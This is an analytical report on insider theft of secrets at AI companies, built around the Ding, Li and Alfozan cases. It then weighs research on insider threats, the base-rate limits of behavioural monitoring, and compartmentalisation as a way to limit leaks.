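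### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. Between May 2022 and spring 2023 he copied confidential documents to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that the charges were based on 105 of them.

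These documents described the hardware and software for training models rather than the models themselves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. A competitor could not have run a Google model with this material, but might have used it to build a cheaper or faster data centre.

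At 3,000 characters a page, the 14,000 pages Ding copied contain about 42 megabytes of text. A limit of one gigabyte a day on outgoing data could delay a thief of model weights for years, but it would not have slowed Ding. He copied about 40 pages a day on average, no more than an engineer might read for work.

### How Google found out

Google already had many of the usual safeguards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes guards, cameras, door badges and a system that logged certain data transfers out of the network. Only staff whose work related to the secrets, including Ding, could open them. Google also restricted network access for employees travelling in China, and its security team received an alert if someone's account and door badge were in use in different places. Prosecutors had reason to describe these measures generously, because information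 counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it.

Ding copied the documents by an indirect route, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection. The table lists the main events as alleged in the indictment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading documents |
| June 13, 2022 | The head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, begins emailing him about a job as chief technology officer |
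| October 2022 to March 2023 | Ding stays in China and meets investors on Rongshu's behalf |
| May 2, 2023 | The first series of uploads ends |
| By May 30, 2023 | Ding founds his own Chinese company, Zhisuan |
| November 24, 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more Google files while in China |
| December 8, 2023 | A Google investigator questions him |
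| December 26, 2023 | He resigns |
| December 29, 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation and finds the earlier uploads |

Google's monitoring detected the December upload within six days. Ding told the investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Google apparently accepted this, because it found the earlier uploads only three weeks later, when it heard about the Beijing presentation and searched his network history.

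Google took 587 days, or about 19 months, to discover the first upload. The evidence was in its own records, but nobody had a reason to search them until someone connected Ding with another company. If the investigator had searched them on December 8, Google would have found the uploads before Ding resigned.

A colleague also helped Ding, perhaps without knowing why it mattered. Security footage showed the colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work. Door records are therefore reliable only if employees refuse to scan badges for each other.

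### Theft, but not espionage

The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the person intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related charges of this kind.

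Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not legally qualify as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). They accused Google and the prosecutors of turning workplace rules into criminal law. They also said he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work, and that many Silicon Valley founders start planning a company before they leave their jobs, according to The Wire China.

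Prosecutors had considerable evidence that Ding wanted to work with the Chinese state. He cited national AI policy in a presentation for investors. In his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, he wrote that his product would help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". An internal Zhisuan memo described plans to sell services to government agencies.

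All of this evidence dated from autumn 2023 or later, months after Ding finished the uploads on which prosecutors based the theft charges. Judge Vince Chhabria said at the June hearing that he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that the theft had continued until December, when Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer. Chhabria answered that they had not presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

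Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on August 20 Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the theft convictions. He had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to the legal news service MLex. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* also distinguishes between a company in China and the Chinese government.

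On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000.

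In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had backed Zhisuan, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions do not require a trial, so they are not a finding that MiraclePlus knew about the theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was by then appealing his conviction.

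Google may have lost very little in practice. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone. Before sentencing, his lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, 2026). They pointed out that, in the judge's view, Ding had built no product from the documents and seemed unable to get his start-up going. Zhisuan lacked the engineers and money needed to copy Google's data centres. A well-funded competitor might have made much more use of the same 14,000 pages.

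### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI sued the engineer Xuechen Li in a federal court in California in August 2025. According to its complaint, Li had helped to develop the company's chatbot, Grok, and copied confidential files in late July, after accepting a job at OpenAI, a direct competitor, and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. An employee who has sold their shares no longer loses money on them if a leak harms the company.

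xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, about two and a half weeks later, in a routine review of its security logs. It also says that Li admitted taking files when he met the company on August 14, and that it later found material on his devices that he had not disclosed. This is xAI's account of an admission, not a guilty plea or a verdict. In early September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was meant to prevent harm while the case went on, and did not settle whether Li had stolen anything.

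Later that month xAI sued OpenAI over its hiring of xAI staff. xAI accused a second engineer of copying source code, and a former finance executive of taking knowledge of how xAI builds data centres so quickly. OpenAI said it had no interest in other laboratories' trade secrets and called the suit harassment by Musk.

Judge Lin first dismissed that suit in February 2026 and dismissed it again four months later. A judge considering whether to dismiss a case assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. In February Lin found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal or used anything they took. Lin did not decide in either dismissal whether the engineers had copied the files, because xAI has to prove that against them separately.

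The two suits show that a company can detect copying much more easily than it can prove that a competitor benefited. xAI could search its own logs for files leaving its network, but it could not see what people did with their knowledge inside OpenAI. The accusation against the finance executive was even harder to prove, because someone who remembers how a company builds data centres doesn't need to copy anything.

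### The recorder at OpenAI

One alleged theft involved a recording device rather than files. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found the device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan put it there about two days earlier. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's announcement.

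Alfozan was an insider, but he had no permission to enter the room or attend meetings there. Prosecutors say that before the device appeared, he used workplace software to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. They also say that security footage placed him near the room about six times in September. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one after finding the device. According to the FBI, the new camera recorded Alfozan entering the room on October 5 and checking behind the television (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The same day, staff allegedly found his wallet and a second recorder in a bag he had left in another room.

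The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. His lawyer asked the public to withhold judgement. He has since pleaded not guilty, according to a CNBC report relayed in RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026), and no court has yet tested the evidence.

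Prosecutors believe Alfozan wanted to record confidential discussions of OpenAI's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with a recording. Prosecutors have not accused him of working for a government or a competitor, and his nationality is not evidence that he did.

OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This statement is reassuring about files, but it does not cover conversations. Executives may discuss plans, unreleased results and the reasons for a change of direction in such a room, and two days of these conversations could be valuable to a rival. The device's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI has not announced what, if anything, the device recorded.

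### The cases compared

| | Ding (Google) | Li (xAI) | Alfozan (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Convicted of theft; a judge overturned the espionage convictions; appeal pending | Civil allegations; xAI says that he admitted taking files | Criminal charge; he has pleaded not guilty |
| Access | Permission to read the documents, but not to copy them to a personal account | Permission to use files for his work, but not to take them | Permission to enter the building, but not the room |
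| Motive | To benefit himself and his start-up, as the judge found | To bring the files to his new job at OpenAI, as xAI alleges | To capture talk about OpenAI's technology, as prosecutors allege |
| Time to discovery | About 19 months after the first upload | About two and a half weeks | About two days |
| What exposed the person | A report of his presentation to investors, then a search of network records | A routine review of security logs | Discovery of the device, then camera footage |
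| What was lost | Designs for AI chips and data centres; no evidence that anyone else received them | Confidential files, by xAI's account; no court has found that OpenAI used them | Unknown; possibly executives' conversations |

Some cases took longer to discover than others, partly because the evidence differed. A recorder hidden behind a television will be found once somebody looks there, but nobody at the company will come across an outside cloud account by accident. Google and xAI both had logs of the copying. xAI says it reviewed its logs routinely, while Google searched most of Ding's records only after becoming suspicious of him for another reason.

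Ding had the broadest access that a court has examined. His job included making one kind of chip run efficiently, but he could also open detailed specifications for another kind. If Google had given him only the documents he needed for each task, he would have had less to copy, although his work might have been slower.

### How much did social ties between companies matter?

None of the three cases is known to involve friends at rival laboratories who talked too freely. Alfozan's case is the clearest example, because prosecutors have not named anyone at another company who was expecting a recording.

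Ding's contacts at other companies seem to have been business relationships. Within weeks of his first upload, Rongshu's chief executive offered him a job at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Investors then wanted to know what he could build. A prosecutor, Molly Priedeman, told the jury that when they asked for more technical detail, Ding uploaded more Google documents. The investors may not have known where his answers came from, but their questions gave him a reason to take more without anyone asking him to steal.

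Li's alleged copying followed a job offer, and xAI claimed that the same OpenAI recruiter had been in touch with both Li and the second engineer. Recruiters contact many people who never take a file, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted the files. Messages between former workmates are central to Apple's suit against OpenAI. They come from consumer hardware staff rather than an AI research team, but they are the best documented example of information passing from one company to another through friendship.

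The known cases do not rule out leaks through friendships between staff at different laboratories. If a researcher had told a housemate about a new training method, neither Google's network records nor xAI's security review would have contained any sign of it.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

A theft becomes public only if somebody finds evidence of it and the company or a prosecutor decides to act on that evidence. Treating the public cases as typical of the rest would therefore introduce selection bias.

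Suppose that in one year, staff at AI companies steal files 10 times and give away a valuable secret in conversation 100 times. Suppose also that a file theft has a 30% chance of becoming public, and a conversation a 0.1% chance:

Expected public cases of file theft: 10 × 0.3 = 3

Expected public cases of conversation: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1

File thefts would make up 97% of the public cases but only 9% of the leaks. More generally:

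ratio in public cases = true ratio × ratio of the chances of exposure

If there were ten conversational leaks for every file theft, and a file theft were 300 times more likely to lead to a public case, there would be 30 public cases of file theft for every public case of a conversational leak. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real chance that a conversational leak becomes public, so nobody can estimate the number of such leaks from the court cases.

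The same filter distorts the time to discovery. If companies discovered half of all thefts within a month and never discovered the rest, the known cases would make it look as if companies always catch thieves within a month. For this reason, an average of the three times in the table would be misleading even if three cases were enough for one.

Known thieves are probably also less careful than unknown ones. Judge Chhabria described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding presented his company at an investor conference while still employed by Google, and made a further upload from Google's network after the first series. He went undetected for 19 months despite taking these risks, so a more careful thief could presumably go undetected for longer, although Google may have improved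 its monitoring since 2023.

Companies also choose which cases to publicise. A laboratory that finds a leak may prefer to dismiss the person quietly, because a lawsuit can embarrass it and worry its customers, and requires it to describe the secret in enough detail for a court to identify. But a lawsuit can also deter other employees from taking files and make it harder for a competitor to recruit. xAI and Apple have both sued OpenAI, which has accused each of them of using the courts against a competitor. Lawsuits may therefore overrepresent leaks to rivals compared with leaks to friendly companies or small start-ups.

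Prosecutors also select cases because they have limited staff, and theft with a possible link to China attracts more political attention than theft by someone moving between two companies in San Francisco. Ding's case received that attention even though the judge rejected the alleged link to the Chinese government. The number of prosecutions involving China is therefore poor evidence of the share of leaks that go there.

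Public cases can also exaggerate the problem, since an accusation may be false or inflated. Alfozan may be acquitted, and xAI may never prove its claims against Li. Counting every lawsuit and criminal charge as a "known theft" would mean assuming that both men are guilty.

Surveys can reveal some of what court records miss. In Dahl and Pedersen's survey of Danish engineers in a single cluster of companies, 9%, or roughly 31 people, said they had picked up technical knowledge about new products. If any of that knowledge was secret, the company that lost it would have had no log to search and probably never found out.

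## What does research on insider threats say about prevention and detection?

Most research on insider threats relies on discovered cases, so it has the same selection bias as the court cases against AI companies' staff. It explains fairly well how organisations missed or mishandled warnings, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to predict which employees will steal. Software that monitors for unusual behaviour can catch some thieves, but most of its alarms are likely to concern innocent people.

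### Where the evidence comes from

CERT, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has the largest collection of insider cases. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 3,000 incidents that the group has gathered since 2001. In each, a court convicted the person responsible or found them liable. Of 1,515 victim organisations, 28% were in finance and insurance and 20% in public administration, but only 6.5% were in information technology.

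*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) cites a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. In other research it cites, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they gave secrets to a foreign government.

Such figures mean little without a comparison group. If half of all employees have a bad experience at work over a similar period, an employee who has one is only 0.92 / 0.5 = 1.84 times as likely to be a spy as the average employee. If one employee in 100,000 is a spy, the chance for someone who has had a bad experience is still less than 2 in 100,000.

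Case histories from nuclear sites and intelligence agencies give more detail about why an organisation failed to act. They cover few incidents, but investigators could usually read internal files and interview the people involved.

### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers argue that people rarely turn against an employer without warning. Their critical path model has four elements that tend to build up in roughly the same order. A person brings predispositions to the job, such as ties to an adversary or a history of breaking rules. Stressors follow, such as debt, a bereavement or a demotion. The person then behaves in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation responds badly or not at all. Very few employees go through all four, and a good response can take someone off the path.

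One of their examples is Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst who gave a huge store of classified documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Manning had a long history of psychological difficulties and knew people in the hacking community before she enlisted. Her family had broken up, other children had bullied her, and she had lost several jobs. She struggled in the army from the start and was recommended for discharge during basic training, but she was not discharged. The army later reprimanded her for posting a YouTube video that showed the inside of a secure facility, and she reacted violently when a superior counselled her about her performance.

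The army ignored a supervisor's advice to discharge Manning and psychologists' advice not to send her abroad. After a violent episode and a demotion, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified files. Meanwhile, she had offered her material to two news organisations, and some of her hacker contacts knew what she was planning.

The warnings look obvious in hindsight, but some came too late. Manning had sent WikiLeaks most of the documents by April 2010, so removing her access when the army demoted her in May would have protected very little. The earlier warnings would have been more useful but were more ambiguous, since many soldiers struggle in basic training and never leak anything.

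Shaw and Sellers also list gender identity disorder, a diagnosis that American psychiatrists had dropped in 2013, among Manning's predispositions. An employer who took such a list literally could treat transgender people as security risks.

Shaw and Sellers suggest that investigators could give a person points for each risk factor and compare the total with known cases. However, they acknowledge that the field's ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", and they recommend the path mainly for assessing employees who have already caused concern. Shaw's later overview, *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, adds "crime scripts", the steps that insiders take to prepare and carry out the act.

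In a study of insider attacks on computer systems at banks and other financial firms, someone else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases, and that person was usually a colleague. A laboratory may therefore learn more from staff who feel able to report a worry than from any points system.

An organisation has the most direct control over its own response, and a harsh response can make things worse. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and after his capture he said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. His explanation may be an excuse, but dismissed employees were responsible for more than 80% of the incidents in a study of sabotage against critical infrastructure.

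CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added advice on dismissals when it revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* in September 2026. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), managers should coordinate with IT and security staff, remove access according to the risk, recover equipment and ensure that former employees can't enter the premises without an escort. These steps protect files and buildings, but they don't prevent former employees from sharing what they remember.

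### Ten mistakes to avoid

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from the nuclear industry, intelligence agencies, banks and other organisations that took security seriously, and draws ten lessons from them, each a warning to managers against a comfortable assumption.

| Mistaken assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Our own people are loyal | Two Sikh bodyguards killed India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, in 1984. She had refused to move Sikh guards away from her house after a crackdown on Sikh separatists |
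| Background checks solve the problem | In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers at Northern Ireland's Northern Bank and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million |
| Somebody will act on obvious warnings | Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 |
| Insiders do not conspire | A group at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1998 |
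| One strong safeguard is enough | Researchers found ways to defeat all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they studied, in about five minutes on average |
| Culture and morale do not matter | Guards at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, ignored alarms in 2012 while an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke in |
| Insiders do not know how security works | Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia inside the FBI, searched its database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him |
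| Staff follow the rules | Managers at Y-12's security contractor told guards in advance which buildings a mock attack would target |
| Only malicious insiders are dangerous | Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist, probably posted the anthrax letters of 2001 to revive interest in the threat and not to kill anyone. Five people died |
| Prevention is enough | The year before the Fukushima accident, a Japanese regulator advised a prefecture against a nuclear drill based on an earthquake. The prefecture practised for heavy snow instead |

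Ivins is an extreme example of someone without malicious intent. An AI laboratory might expect a busy executive to behave more like John Deutch, a CIA director who handled highly sensitive files on an insecure computer connected to the internet.

Hasan's case shows why colleagues may ignore even alarming behaviour. Removing an officer was slow and difficult, the army was short of psychiatrists, and his superiors at one hospital knew he would soon be someone else's responsibility. They gave him good written reviews, while more detailed notes stayed in local files. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew he was exchanging emails with a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was monitoring the emails. A laboratory could easily repeat some of these mistakes with a star researcher whose manager needs a model finished by the end of the month.

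At Y-12, a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. The guards got tired of checking. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and assumed it was construction work.

Another weakness of background checks is that they cover only the past. A man who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 had worked there for many years, and most insiders seem to start out as loyal employees. Checks also can't help much when somebody threatens an honest employee's family.

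Adding rules does not always improve security. Bunn and Sagan quote one security expert's judgement that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless, ineffective or harmful, and they recommend regularly looking for such rules and abolishing them. Employees who have to follow silly rules tend to stop taking the sensible ones seriously.

All of these cases are failures, chosen because they were instructive. Other organisations may have had the same habits for decades without an incident. The cases are therefore good evidence of how safeguards can fail, but not of how often they fail or which ones a laboratory should pay for first.

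### Does supporting staff prevent incidents?

CERT has also studied whether organisations can prevent harm by treating their staff well. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) contrasts negative incentives, such as monitoring and punishment, with positive ones, such as fair pay, supportive managers and help with personal problems. People who believe their employer values them should have less reason to harm it.

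The researchers first rated three disgruntled insiders from −2 to +2 on their engagement with their work, their relations with colleagues and how supported they felt by their organisation. All three scored below zero on support and two did on engagement, but only one did on relations with colleagues, so an employee who gets on well with the team may still be betraying the organisation. Three cases are far too few to generalise from, but they led the researchers to focus on support in a survey.

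Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) reports a survey of members of a group for people who run insider threat programmes, with 23 usable responses from about 90 organisations. One person at each organisation estimated, on scales from 1 to 5, how well supported its staff felt and how often they committed various kinds of computer theft and sabotage. An organisation that scored one point higher on support typically scored 1.04 points lower on misbehaviour (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71).

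This is weak evidence that support prevents theft. The same person supplied both ratings, so someone who liked their employer may have rated it favourably on both. Misbehaviour could also reduce support, because managers who have just dealt with a theft may become less trusting. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot generalise from their sample to other organisations, and they left the question of cause to future research.

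They also built a simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 employees, of whom about 150 are disgruntled at any time. Each year 0.2% of the disgruntled employees attack:

150 × 0.002 × 20 years = 6 incidents

In the researchers' model, halving the rate at which employees became dissatisfied and raising the rate at which they recovered by 50% cut the number of incidents by half. This suggests how large the benefit might be, but it can't test the theory that attacks come from disgruntled staff, because the researchers built that assumption into the model.

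A later article from the same research programme, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, combines the survey with wider research in organisational psychology and concludes more confidently that employers should adopt supportive practices now. It also warns that heavy control can destroy goodwill, because people tend to resist limits on their freedom and privacy. In a follow-up survey, members of the same professional group were significantly concerned that too much control would reduce productivity, weaken trust and drive away valued employees.

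The article suggests keeping monitoring but combining it with, for example, more control for employees over their own work, and combining punishments with a confidential way to complain. Even if the effect on theft is small, a laboratory would lose little by trying this, since fair treatment also helps it keep good researchers. But supportive managers probably won't deter someone who joined on behalf of a foreign intelligence service, or a contented engineer with a very good offer from a competitor.

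### How software decides what is unusual

American government agencies that handle classified information must have insider threat programmes. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) lists monitoring network activity as one of six parts of such a programme. Many companies use behavioural monitoring software for the same purpose.

The software collects records of what each employee does, such as logging in, opening files, sending emails, copying to removable drives and entering buildings. From several weeks or months of these records, it works out what is normal for that person and for others in similar jobs. It then scores new activity by how far it departs from normal. A simple version of the score is:

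score = (today's value − usual average) / usual standard deviation

Suppose an engineer opens an average of 40 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 10. A day with 100 documents scores (100 − 40) / 10 = 6. If the company sets the threshold at 4, the software raises an alarm. Commercial systems combine many measures and often use machine learning, but they also compare current activity with usual activity.

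This method has two problems. Unusual behaviour is often harmless, and the engineer may simply have joined a new project. Theft can also look normal. If someone has copied ten extra documents a day since their first week, their average already includes those copies. Linwei Ding took about 40 pages a day from Google, which might not have stood out either.

Such systems are hard to evaluate because real thefts are rare and companies don't want to publish their employees' emails. Many researchers therefore test detectors on synthetic data. CERT has released a widely used set of computer-generated records from imaginary companies, including logins, emails, web visits and file copying. Some of the imaginary employees commit crimes. In one scenario, an employee starts visiting job websites and then, shortly before leaving, copies far more data than usual to a thumb drive.

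A detector that does well on synthetic records may do much worse in a real office. Real employees go on holiday, change teams, cover for sick colleagues and work all night before a deadline, so they are harder to predict than simulated employees. The detector may also learn to recognise only the few scenarios the designers wrote, which a real thief has no reason to follow. Gardner and colleagues mention validity as a common limitation of synthetic data, and consider real incidents one of the most dependable sources.

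Synthetic data can also contain a far higher share of malicious insiders than an AI laboratory is likely to have. One popular version of the CERT dataset has 1,000 employees, 70 of whom (7%) are malicious.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are malicious insiders. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious insiders and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

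True alarms: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

False alarms: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50

Share of alarms that are right: 4.5 / 54.5 ≈ 8%

If a detector wrongly flags one in every hundred innocent employees, and one employee in 1,000 is guilty, more than nine in ten of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong. Overlooking this effect is what statisticians call base-rate neglect.

The same detector, tested on the synthetic company with 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 employees, would produce 63 true alarms and about nine false ones, so 87% of its alarms would be right. A researcher could honestly report that figure, yet 92% of the alarms could still be false at a company that bought the detector.

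For half the alarms to be right in the company of 5,000, the detector would have to flag no more than about one innocent employee in 1,100. The company could get closer to this by raising the threshold for an alarm, but it would miss more real thieves.

False alarms take a lot of time to investigate. If each of the roughly 54 alarms takes 20 hours, the company spends almost 1,100 hours on them, or about 240 hours for each malicious insider it finds. Investigators who clear one innocent person after another may also start to clear people too quickly, much as the guards at Y-12 stopped checking their alarms.

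If the company ran the detector every month and its mistakes were random, it would flag about 11% of innocent employees at least once in a year (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11), or around 570 people. In practice, it would probably flag the same innocent people repeatedly, such as those who work at night or whose jobs involve unusual files. Fewer employees would then come under suspicion, but they would have good reason to feel persecuted.

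An alarm should therefore lead to a discreet check, not an accusation. The investigator can first search the records for an innocent explanation, such as a new assignment. This protects morale and avoids giving a loyal employee a grievance. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends that investigators look for evidence against their suspicions as well as for them, which seems especially important when nine out of ten suspicions are wrong.

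Some people in the security industry are sceptical of monitoring for similar reasons. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Mika Aalto, chief executive of the training company Hoxhunt, compares insiders to "needles in boxes of needles" because they are authorised users who mostly do their normal jobs. Aalto argues that monitoring based on fear has failed to change behaviour and that companies should coach employees instead. Hoxhunt sells such training, but the comparison is a good one.

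### Combining alarms with other evidence

Defenders of monitoring reply that nobody has to act on a single alarm. Suppose the company also checks whether each flagged person has tried to open files unrelated to their work. Assume that half of the malicious insiders have done so, but only 2% of the innocent employees:

Malicious insiders with both signs: 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25

Innocent employees with both signs: 50 × 0.02 = 1

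Share who are malicious: 2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 69%

This is a great improvement, but if the company investigates only people who show both signs, it misses more than half of its malicious insiders. It can miss fewer by investigating those people first and people who show only the first sign later.

The calculation also assumes that the two signs are independent among innocent people, which is often untrue. An engineer who has just joined a project may open an unusual number of files and try to open some that their previous work didn't require. If 20% of the innocent people with an alarm also show the second sign, ten innocent people show both signs instead of one, and the share of people with both signs who are malicious falls to 18%. Evidence from a different source, such as a colleague's report, usually helps more than a second alarm based on the same computer records.

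On January 28, 2026, CISA published advice on building a team from several disciplines to manage insider threats. The advice is officially for critical infrastructure, but Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* notes that it is also relevant elsewhere. CISA's September guide recommends governance groups with members from physical security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy teams, Security Today reports. CISA considers that guide suitable for any organisation, however mature its security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

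A team like this might have noticed that Hasan's written reviews did not match what his colleagues knew. A human resources officer can also explain an alarm that puzzles a security analyst, for example by mentioning that the employee has changed jobs. However, members of the professional group that CERT surveyed say one of their main difficulties is getting departments to cooperate and share data. The combined records are also extremely sensitive. A team that can see employees' health problems, complaints and emails needs supervision itself, particularly because someone in Hanssen's position could use the records to avoid getting caught.

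### What fits AI laboratories poorly

Some of the usual warning signs are normal at an AI laboratory. In CERT's records, the most common concerning behaviour is going to work for a competitor, which occurred in 89 incidents. Suspicious foreign travel is third, with 55. But AI researchers often move to competitors, and many have family abroad. A laboratory that treated these as warnings would suspect much of its staff, especially those born in other countries.

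Contact with competitors poses a similar problem. Shaw and Sellers count earlier contact with members of a competing group as a predisposition, even if the person's job explains it. Almost anyone who has worked at another laboratory meets that description. Laboratories hire such people partly for that experience, so the sign does little to distinguish a future thief from an ordinary recruit.

The critical path also assumes that something goes wrong in a person's life or work. That fits many spies and saboteurs, but a researcher can leave on good terms, for more money, and take a valuable idea along. A researcher who enjoys discussing technical problems may give something away without going through any stage of the path.

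Normal behaviour is also hard to define for researchers. People who train models may copy very large files, start jobs in the middle of the night and switch to a different problem the following week. A detector that tolerates all this would miss many thefts, while a stricter one would raise even more false alarms than in the example.

Accounts differ on how much the revised CISA guide covers AI development. Security Today reports that the guide warns of insiders who could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. SecureWorld says the guide's AI material covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees. Neither account mentions advice on protecting research ideas.

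Fast containment matters more when ideas leak than it did for most of the information in older cases. Research cited in the CISA guide puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. A bank that stops a fraud after 81 days still prevents later losses. But if a training method gives a laboratory only a three-month lead, a rival may have had most of the benefit after 81 days, and the laboratory can't take back what the rival's researchers have learned.

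The most serious mismatch is that monitoring covers files but not conversations. In CERT's records, the five most common ways of taking information out are email (141 incidents), removable media (90), paper (80), the web (61) and speech (42). Speech makes up about a tenth of the total for these five methods, but its true share is almost certainly higher because conversations rarely leave a trace.

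Suppose three of the five malicious insiders in the base-rate example only talk and never copy a file. The detector can catch at most 90% of the other two, or 1.8 people, while still producing 50 false alarms. About 3% of its alarms are then correct, and the company misses nearly two-thirds of its malicious insiders. These figures leave out well-meaning employees who say too much, and they may well outnumber the malicious ones.

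A laboratory can train its staff to recognise elicitation and tell them clearly which subjects are secret. Good treatment might also make people more careful about what they say, but the CERT survey doesn't show whether it does, because Moore and colleagues asked only about theft and sabotage by computer. Researchers who feel valued may want to protect their employer's secrets, but they may also be proud of their work and eager to talk about it.

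## How can a laboratory limit who knows what?

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person can reach only the part needed for their work. Monitoring software is unlikely to catch an engineer who leaks information only in conversation, but compartmentalisation limits what that engineer knows and can reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle of their five insight security levels, each matched to one of the five levels of adversary.

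The levels are cumulative. They also build on the measures that RAND listed in 2024 for protecting model weights, although a laboratory may choose different levels for its weights and its insights. For example, it could protect its weights at level four and its insights at level two if it thinks thieves mainly want the weights.

### How compartments limit a leak

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and four important secrets, and each researcher has a 1% chance a year of leaking everything they know. If everyone knows all four secrets:

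Chance that at least one person leaks: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The laboratory then loses all four secrets at once. If it instead divides the researchers into four compartments of 25, each with one secret:

Chance that a particular secret leaks: 1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

Chance that all four leak: 0.22⁴ ≈ 0.2%

The chance that somebody leaks something is still 63%, because the researchers are no more careful than before. But the average number of secrets lost in a year falls from about 2.5 to 0.9.

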